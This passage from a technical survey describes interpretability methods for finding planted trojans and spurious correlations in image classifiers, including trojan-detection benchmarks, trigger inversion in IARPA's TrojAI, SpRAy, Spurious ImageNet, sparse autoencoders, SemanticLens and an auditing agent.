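| Type | Share who chose the right trigger | Average |
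|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji 82%, clownfish 92%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style | jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, jellybeans 27%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Natural feature | fork 85%, apple 3%, sandwich 88%, donut 76% | 63% |

The overall average is about 45%, so the runner-up did not beat the old record. The average for style triggers is exactly what random guessing would produce. The two patches that work only on one class were harder to recognize than the two that work on any picture. Two of each is too few to be sure, but combinations of patch and class would plausibly be harder to find.

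People's success varied more from trigger to trigger than the averages show. They recognized the fork easily, but the pictures for the apple led them to the wrong answer more often than guessing would have. Casper and colleagues conclude that people can discover every patch and natural-feature trigger with at least one of the methods. But an inspector would not know in advance which method to trust for a given fault.

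In a harder task in the competition, entrants had to identify four secret natural-feature trojans without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked only 17.6% to 40.0% of the time. Yun's team and Nicolson identified all four. Moore's team found three, as did Tagade and Rumbelow, and an entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to turn the name of a concept, such as "carrot", into a vector in one of the network's layers. It then calculates that vector's attribution to a class, as an atlas does for activation vectors from photographs. An inspector can test a concept without having a photograph of it, as long as it is on the list of words.

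Most concepts that support "drum" are harmless, so Nicolson repeated the calculation on an ordinary ImageNet network and looked for concepts that mattered only in the trojaned one. Yun's team also compared the two networks. Both entries that found all four secret triggers relied on a clean network, which an inspector may not have.

### Does an abnormal network look abnormal?

An inspector needs some sign that a network has a fault before they can identify it. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualizations of abnormal networks differ from those of normal ones. They used 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random seed used for training.

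One of the five methods tested, Caricatures, is closely related to atlas icons. It synthesizes an image that produces the same responses in a layer as a given photograph, using the plain dot product to score the match. The other four methods, which include integrated gradients, mark important pixels in the photograph.

For each photograph, they calculated

A = (average distance from the inspected network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance among the normal networks' pictures),

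where the distance approximates how different two pictures look to a person. If the normal pictures differ by 0.2 on average and the inspected one differs from them by 0.3, A is 1.5. The researchers averaged A over 50 ordinary test photographs, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of all 12 normal ones.

| How the network was abnormal | Networks | Detected by Caricatures | Detected by integrated gradients |
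|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy, stylized or adversarially altered images | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Contained a trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Trained on images with the class number written in a corner | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Trained without one of the 1,000 classes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the networks in the first row were noticeably less accurate than normal, so an ordinary test would have caught them anyway. The number in the corner is a purely spurious correlation, and Caricatures missed it in three of the four networks. None of the five methods detected a missing class. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out a class hardly changes the features a network learns, because most features are used for many classes.

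More encouragingly, caricatures detected all six trojans, even though none of the 50 photographs contained a trigger. Planting a trojan can therefore change how a network responds to clean pictures, though the change does not reveal the trigger. But Denain and Steinhardt altered 30% to 50% of the training photographs for half of these trojans, compared with about 1 in 3,000 for a patch in the later benchmark. They deliberately made the test easy, so a method's failures are more informative than its successes.

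They also tested whether the pictures look most abnormal for the inputs on which the network misbehaves. The measure was the probability that a photograph with an abnormal response gets a higher abnormality score than a normal one, so guessing would give 50%. For trojans, the four pixel-marking methods scored at least 94%, while caricatures scored close to 50% in most layers and 69% to 93% in the last layer tested. For the numbers in the corner, nearly all the caricature scores were close to 50%.

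### Reconstructing the trigger

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams built software to judge whether a network contained a trojan, and the organizers tested it on networks the teams had not seen. The report identifies two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights, while trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger.

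In its simplest form, trigger inversion looks for a mask m and a pattern p such that the altered photographs

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

get the same wrong label for many different photographs x. The mask is 1 where the pattern covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere, and the algorithm tries to keep the covered area small. It can repeat this for every possible wrong label. Almost any label is attainable with a large enough patch, but a planted trigger usually makes a much smaller one sufficient, so an unusually small mask is suspicious.

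Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, with acceptable results in more than half of the test rounds. In the five image-classification rounds they list for it, the best inversion software had an 86% to 93% chance of giving a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a clean one. But trigger inversion needs a lot of computing time, assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and can fail when several triggers lead to the same label.

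TABOR is a trigger-inversion method too, yet its pictures were among the least useful to people in the 2023 survey. The two results are compatible, because software can detect that a suspiciously small patch exists even if the patch looks like noise to a person. The TrojAI teams also had many example networks to learn from and simpler triggers to find, such as coloured polygons. The final report calls for methods that present their findings in a form people can interpret, as atlases were meant to do.

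### Would an atlas show the fork?

An atlas made from clean photographs cannot show the smiley emoji, because none of the sampled activation vectors come from an image containing one. More clean photographs, a finer grid or better icons would not help. The inspector could add pictures of stickers and symbols to the sample, but would have to guess what kinds to include. For the wallet trojan, even pictures of green stars would not be enough, since the star has to be on a wallet.

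The fork is different, because some clean ImageNet photographs contain forks. If 1 in 1,500 photographs has one, a sample of a million includes about 670. If the fork covers a tenth of the positions in each, the atlas would include about 67 vectors from forks. If these count strongly towards "cicada", the class atlas for "cicada" could have an icon that looks like cutlery, which would stand out among the wings and leaves at least as clearly as the baseball among the sharks.

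With 100,000 vectors, only about seven would come from forks, too few for the released notebook to give them their own cell. In a cell shared with other vectors, averaging might hide the fork. Nobody has reported this experiment, although the network from the benchmark would suit it well.

### Planted and natural faults

A tool that scores poorly on planted faults may still be useful for finding natural ones. In 2023, Casper and colleagues doubted that failing their test was strong evidence against a tool. They also warned that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. In 2024, they described such benchmarks as a basic sanity check.

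TrojAI's researchers directly compared the strength of planted and natural faults. They optimized patches to fool clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. On the trojaned networks, they looked at small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs with a planted trigger. Of these, 73% produced the planted label, and most of those resembled the original trigger. Apart from these rediscovered triggers, the patches worked about equally well on both kinds of network, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always worked.

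The natural-feature trojans are closer to natural faults in strength. The fork trojan works 30.8% of the time and the donut trojan 42.8%, compared with 45% for the noodles that make the classifier label a frying pan as a wok. But the researchers chose the planted labels at random, so a fork in a picture for "cicada" is obviously out of place. A viewer could easily overlook noodles next to a wok because they look normal there.

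In another respect, natural faults should suit an atlas better than planted ones. A network can learn a spurious correlation only from cues in its training photographs, so a large enough sample of those photographs will contain the cue. Carter and colleagues found the noodles in such a sample. Comparing the network with a clean one worked well in the competition, but it probably would not have helped them, because another network trained on the same photographs would likely associate noodles with woks too.

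## Source tags on horse photographs: searching whole classes for misleading cues

Carter and colleagues found the noodle correlation because someone looked closely at one pair of classes and noticed an odd icon. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to study that way, so several groups have developed methods for searching whole classes for suspicious patterns, which a person can then check.

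One of these methods appeared within weeks of the atlas article. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped the photographs of a class by which parts of them had influenced the classifier's output, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

### Clustering heatmaps

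Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without layers of neurons, which summarizes edge patterns in eight areas of the picture and calculates a weighted sum. The two classifiers recognized horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design.

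To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the classifier's output and passes it back, step by step, to the pixels. If unit j has the relevance R_j and its inputs contributed the amounts z_ij, input i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. Coloring the pixels by their scores produces a heatmap.

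The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector heatmaps instead highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection as a benchmark. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it "horse". When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the label changed to "horse".

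The same classifier recognized boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Boats below the horizon counted as evidence against "boat" because they hid some of the water.

Finding these faults took a person looking at one heatmap after another. The researchers therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which shrinks all the heatmaps of a class to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, and links each one to those most similar to it. The links form a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 otherwise. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds the number of links of each heatmap, the number of zero eigenvalues of

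L = D − W

equals the number of completely separate groups. With four heatmaps linked only in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes the smallest eigenvalues close to zero instead of exactly zero. A sudden jump after them then indicates how many groups there are.

For the Fisher vector classifier and the class "horse", SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other things found at show-jumping events. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, in upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, presumably because it covers so few pixels.

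SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network takes square inputs, so they had filled out each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

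The Fisher vector classifier has no activation vectors for an atlas to map. Even for a classifier that had them, an atlas would probably have missed the strips, because Carter and colleagues left out positions at the edge of the picture, and a plain blue icon would look like sky anyway.

But SpRAy compares where the relevant pixels are, while an atlas groups activation vectors regardless of their position. Comparing positions suits a tag that is always in the same corner. (The tag probably ended up in two groups because resizing upright and wide photographs moves the corner text to different cells.) Noodles can be anywhere in a photograph of a wok, so their heatmaps might not form a group. SpRAy would also have missed the baseball, because it examines one class at a time and photographs of sharks contain no baseballs. The atlas revealed the baseball because the sample included every class.

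### A catalogue of cues in ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, which found the fireboats' jets of water, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It used the layer just before the logits in a ResNet-50, where a neuron's contribution to a logit is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. For each training photograph of a class, the researchers listed the contributions of all 2,048 neurons to that class's logit. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists varied most. For example, about 15% of the "hummingbird" photographs show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one, so neurons that respond to feeders tend to vary together.

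Let ψ(x) be the list of contributions for photograph x, m the average list for the class, and v one of the directions. The amount that this component adds to the logit is

α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (ψ(x) − m)).

Suppose there are only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). In one photograph, their contributions are 3 and 4 above the class average. The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the entries of v add up to 1.4. Multiplying these gives α = 7, the full amount by which the two neurons raised the logit above its average.

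For each class, the computer synthesized an image from plain grey for each of the 128 components that varied most. It kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then viewed each image alongside heatmaps and the five training photographs with the highest α. The component counted as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class's object, the photographs consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object.

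This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The first person marked 337 components, and a second person reduced the list to 322 in 233 classes after checking them. *Salient ImageNet* had listed 630 cues in 357 classes, but it did not require a cue to be harmful. It had missed the bird feeder because it examined only the five most important neurons of each class, and for "hummingbird" these showed similar things.

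To check that the cues were enough on their own, the researchers searched a collection of nine million other photographs. They found photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and plants without koalas, and four networks all assigned these to the missing object's class. In some of the photographs, bees were sitting on the feeder, and the networks still labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. These photographs are better evidence than images with a pasted patch, because nothing in them has been covered or added.

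The researchers turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs per cue. For the class "fireboat", the cue is the jet of water. This method might have trouble finding the water under the boat, even if that cue were harmful. Nearly all fireboat photographs show water, so its contribution would vary little and mostly disappear into the class average. An atlas can show such a cue, as the "fireboat" map did. Like SpRAy, the method would also miss the baseballs, because it uses only photographs of the class it is examining.

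A network's score on the test set is the chance that it assigns the class a higher probability for a real photograph of the class than for a photograph with only the cue, so a perfect score is 1. The scores are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in practice, because the test set includes a cue-only photograph only if at least two of four networks had already mislabelled it.

The proposed repair, SpuFix, subtracts α from the logit whenever a spurious component raises it. In the example with two neurons, it would subtract 7. Transferring the repair to another network requires finding the direction in that network's last layer that best follows the original component across the same training photographs. This requires no retraining or new labels.

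| Network | Score before SpuFix | Score after SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1%, 81.1% |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0%, 85.9% |

The ResNet-50 has low accuracy because it was trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. The researchers chose such a network because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise instead of the synthetic images.

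SpuFix helped this network far more than the others. For ViT-B, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection helped more than SpuFix did. That collection has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags and bird feeders, so training on it can teach a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Even so, the classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

### Sparse autoencoders

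ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches, often 196, and combines information across them at every layer. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), its neurons tend to be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks. Researchers therefore often study vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton used to separate the meanings of neurons in InceptionV1.

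A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from it. In a common version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z measures how strongly one feature is present, and the corresponding column of W_dec gives that feature's direction.

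Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the features "noodles" and "metal bowl" have the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The activation vector (2, 5, 3) is then 2 times "noodles" plus 3 times "metal bowl". The second neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to both features, but they are separate features with different directions.

An atlas averages the activation vectors in each cell, which can hide a feature that only a few of them share. A sparse autoencoder with a feature for noodles could still pick out the few vectors that come from patches containing noodles. It can be trained on much the same kind of data as an atlas uses, since *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also samples activation vectors from random patches.

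The drawback of an autoencoder is that it produces thousands of features in no particular order. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people examined 200 features in each layer of three transformers, about 6,600 in total. In every layer, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some represented things like the space between two objects. The researchers also used the features to make ImageNet classifiers rely less on spurious cues through simple edits guided by a person.

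Someone who already knows the cue can select the features automatically. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits the training photographs into those with the cue and those without it. It then sets to zero every feature whose average activation is higher in the photographs with the cue by more than a threshold τ. The researchers chose τ to help the group of photographs on which CLIP did worst without harming the other groups too much. Because the split requires knowing the cue in advance, this method cannot discover new cues.

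Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also tried to automate the discovery. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict the output of the network's calculations in the same layer and later ones. The trained weights therefore show how strongly a feature in one layer feeds into a feature in another. A large weight can be misleading if the two features are rarely active at the same time, so they multiplied each weight by how often the features are active together.

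To test the resulting links, they disabled the ten most important earlier features for each of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.44 in an ordinary vision transformer and from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP. Disabling random features lowered the ordinary transformer's accuracy only to 0.66 and raised CLIP's to 0.66, so differences of a few points probably mean little here.

Chen and colleagues looked for suspicious links between features by comparing each link's strength with how often its two features are active together, which requires no human labels. They also disabled the features responsible for individual mistakes, which beat earlier methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

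They believe their work is the first aimed at uncovering spurious correlations without domain knowledge. SpRAy did not require knowledge of the source tag in advance either, although a person had to interpret the groups it found. Similar work on larger models still involves people. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on Google's Gemma 3 but had human experts assemble the features into explanations, an approach they considered more accurate than automated methods.

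Some methods for transformers need no learned features. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch at a time and measures the effect on the prediction. Networks with the same design relied on spurious cues to substantially different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. *SpurLens* (2025) traces such cues in Qwen2-VL, a model that combines an image encoder with a language model. Simple classifiers trained on the encoder's output alone showed a similar average drop in accuracy when the usual cue was missing. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the encoder, the part an inspector could map.

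### A map that can be searched

Someone checking whether a network responds to source tags can't quickly find them in an atlas. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a map that can be searched with words. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute behind the map, offers an interactive demonstration online.

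SemanticLens maps neurons instead of activation vectors. For each neuron, it collects the photographs that activate it most, usually about 30, and crops them to the relevant part. A version of CLIP converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. CLIP can convert a word into the same kind of list, so a search for "watermark" returns the neurons whose average lists are most similar to the word's. UMAP then arranges all the neurons on a plane.

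In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this search found neurons for watermarks and other text printed over photographs. The researchers then listed features that a detector for the class "ox" should use, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and looked at the important neurons that matched nothing on the list. These neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen.

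Next, they used an image generator to make pictures that contained a person, a palm tree or a cart, but no ox. When a picture contained only one of these cues, its "ox" logit was almost always lower than those of real ox photographs, with a separation score above 0.98 on the scale used for Spurious ImageNet. When pictures contained all three, the score fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them. Testing one pasted object at a time could therefore miss a fault that depends on several cues together.

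The researchers checked 26 more classes and found neurons for spurious or background features in all of them, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". This part of the audit measured how important the neurons were in the network, so it does not show that a picture of a child would be labeled "screwdriver".

SemanticLens can also place several networks on the same map, which Carter and colleagues could not do with atlases. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50. The less trained version used the same mop-like feature for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a coat of long white cords, while the more extensively trained version had a separate feature for the dog. More training seems to have replaced a shared detector with a more specific one, although this is a single example.

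They also tested two repairs on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. The network used red skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. Removing the 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer that responded to such cues slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs. But when the researchers added a red tint to photographs without melanoma, the repaired network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Only the other repair, retraining the network on photographs with artificially added cues, made it much less sensitive to them. Deleting the neurons that visibly respond to a cue may therefore leave much of the network's reliance on that cue in place.

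The same search could have missed the baseball. If the pictures that excite the shark neuron most are all baseballs, SemanticLens would place it among the neurons for sports equipment. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, its average would match neither. Carter and colleagues' atlas avoids both problems because it includes weaker responses and shows combinations of neurons. It also arranges these combinations by how similar they are within the network, whereas the layout of SemanticLens is based on similarity in CLIP.

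### Mapping the causes of one feature

The atlases of Carter and colleagues show what supports a class but not what counts against it. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to show both for a single feature, and they call the result a Feature Attribution Atlas.

A feature can be inactive because nothing excites or inhibits it, as may happen when a curve detector is applied to a patch of plain sky. It can also be inactive because excitation and inhibition cancel, as when one curve adds 6 to the detector's input and a curve in the opposite direction subtracts 6. The output is zero in both cases, but only the second shows what the detector's negative weights are for.

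To make the atlas, the researchers first calculated how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributed to the feature, positively or negatively, in 100,000 training photographs. They kept the 10,000 photographs with the largest contributions overall. UMAP then arranged these by their lists of contributions, so photographs that affect the feature for similar reasons are close together. The researchers made the grid, averages and icons as in the original method. Each icon's border color shows how strongly the icon activates the feature.

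In the atlas of one neuron in mixed3b of InceptionV1, some icons combine patterns that excite the neuron with smooth areas that inhibit it. The borders show only moderate activation. An atlas of the whole layer would contain such patterns too, but it would not show that their effects on the neuron partly cancel out. A single-neuron atlas requires the inspector to choose a feature first, so it is better for explaining a suspicious feature than for finding one.

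The calculation is essentially the attribution formula that Carter and colleagues used, and Hamblin and colleagues tested how well it works. For every ImageNet validation photograph, they added up the contributions to each of 20 randomly chosen logits. In several networks, the totals from most hidden layers correlated almost perfectly with the actual logits, but the totals from very early layers or pixels did not. This supports the claim in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that attribution from hidden layers is more consistent. But the total can be right even if individual contributions are wrong, and the correlation was weaker in networks with batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations.

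Hamblin and colleagues also warn that superposition can make a picture excite an unrelated feature, and the network then needs negative weights to cancel the effect. As a result, the picture has large positive and negative contributions and can end up in the atlas. The border helps to judge such cases. If a baseball appeared in a shark feature's atlas but did not activate the feature, the network would be cancelling the interference, and the icon would not indicate a fault.

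### Agents that test their own guesses

With all these methods, a person still has to think of an explanation or judge one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gave both tasks to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The agent, SAIA, writes short programs to run experiments on an image model. It can look up the photographs that score highest for a class, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure how the scores change.

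SAIA tests each conclusion on new pictures. Suppose it concludes that a model recognizes teddy bears better in classrooms. A second copy of the language model writes descriptions of teddy bears in classrooms and elsewhere, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the two groups' scores are too similar, SAIA searches for another explanation and starts again. In one such case, it found that the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear. SAIA can repeat this process up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

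To test SAIA, the researchers built 130 models with known faults of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a cue, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the cue is missing. The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge whether SAIA's description or a competing one was closer to the truth. For the models with strong faults, SAIA's description won about 60% of the comparisons against each of three simpler methods, where 50% would mean no difference.

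Ten more models relied on two cues each. SAIA identified both cues in four of the five models that needed both together, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. An earlier agent, which did not test its conclusions in this way, never identified both cues.

When tested on real models, SAIA reported that CLIP gives higher scores to teachers in classrooms and scientists in traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector that the researchers tested for use in self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It also detected cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. An atlas would be unlikely to reveal the cyclist problem, because each icon represents the response at one position, not the angle of a whole object. SAIA also needs no access to a model's internals.

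However, SAIA's test pictures all contain the object, so they show whether a cue raises the score but not whether the cue is enough on its own. A classroom may be fair context for recognizing a teacher, but relying on a crosswalk to recognize a pedestrian is more worrying, since pedestrians also cross where there is none.

The agent also depends on what its language model treats as plausible. It did worse when the researchers built models with unusual preferences, such as a glasses detector that favours younger wearers, and they suspect this was partly because of the language model's priors. A baseball next to a whale is a much stranger combination, and SAIA would have to generate that hypothesis before it could test it, whereas Carter and colleagues only had to recognize the baseball in an atlas. An atlas can also show several cues for a class side by side, while SAIA tends to stop once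 it has found one that explains the scores.
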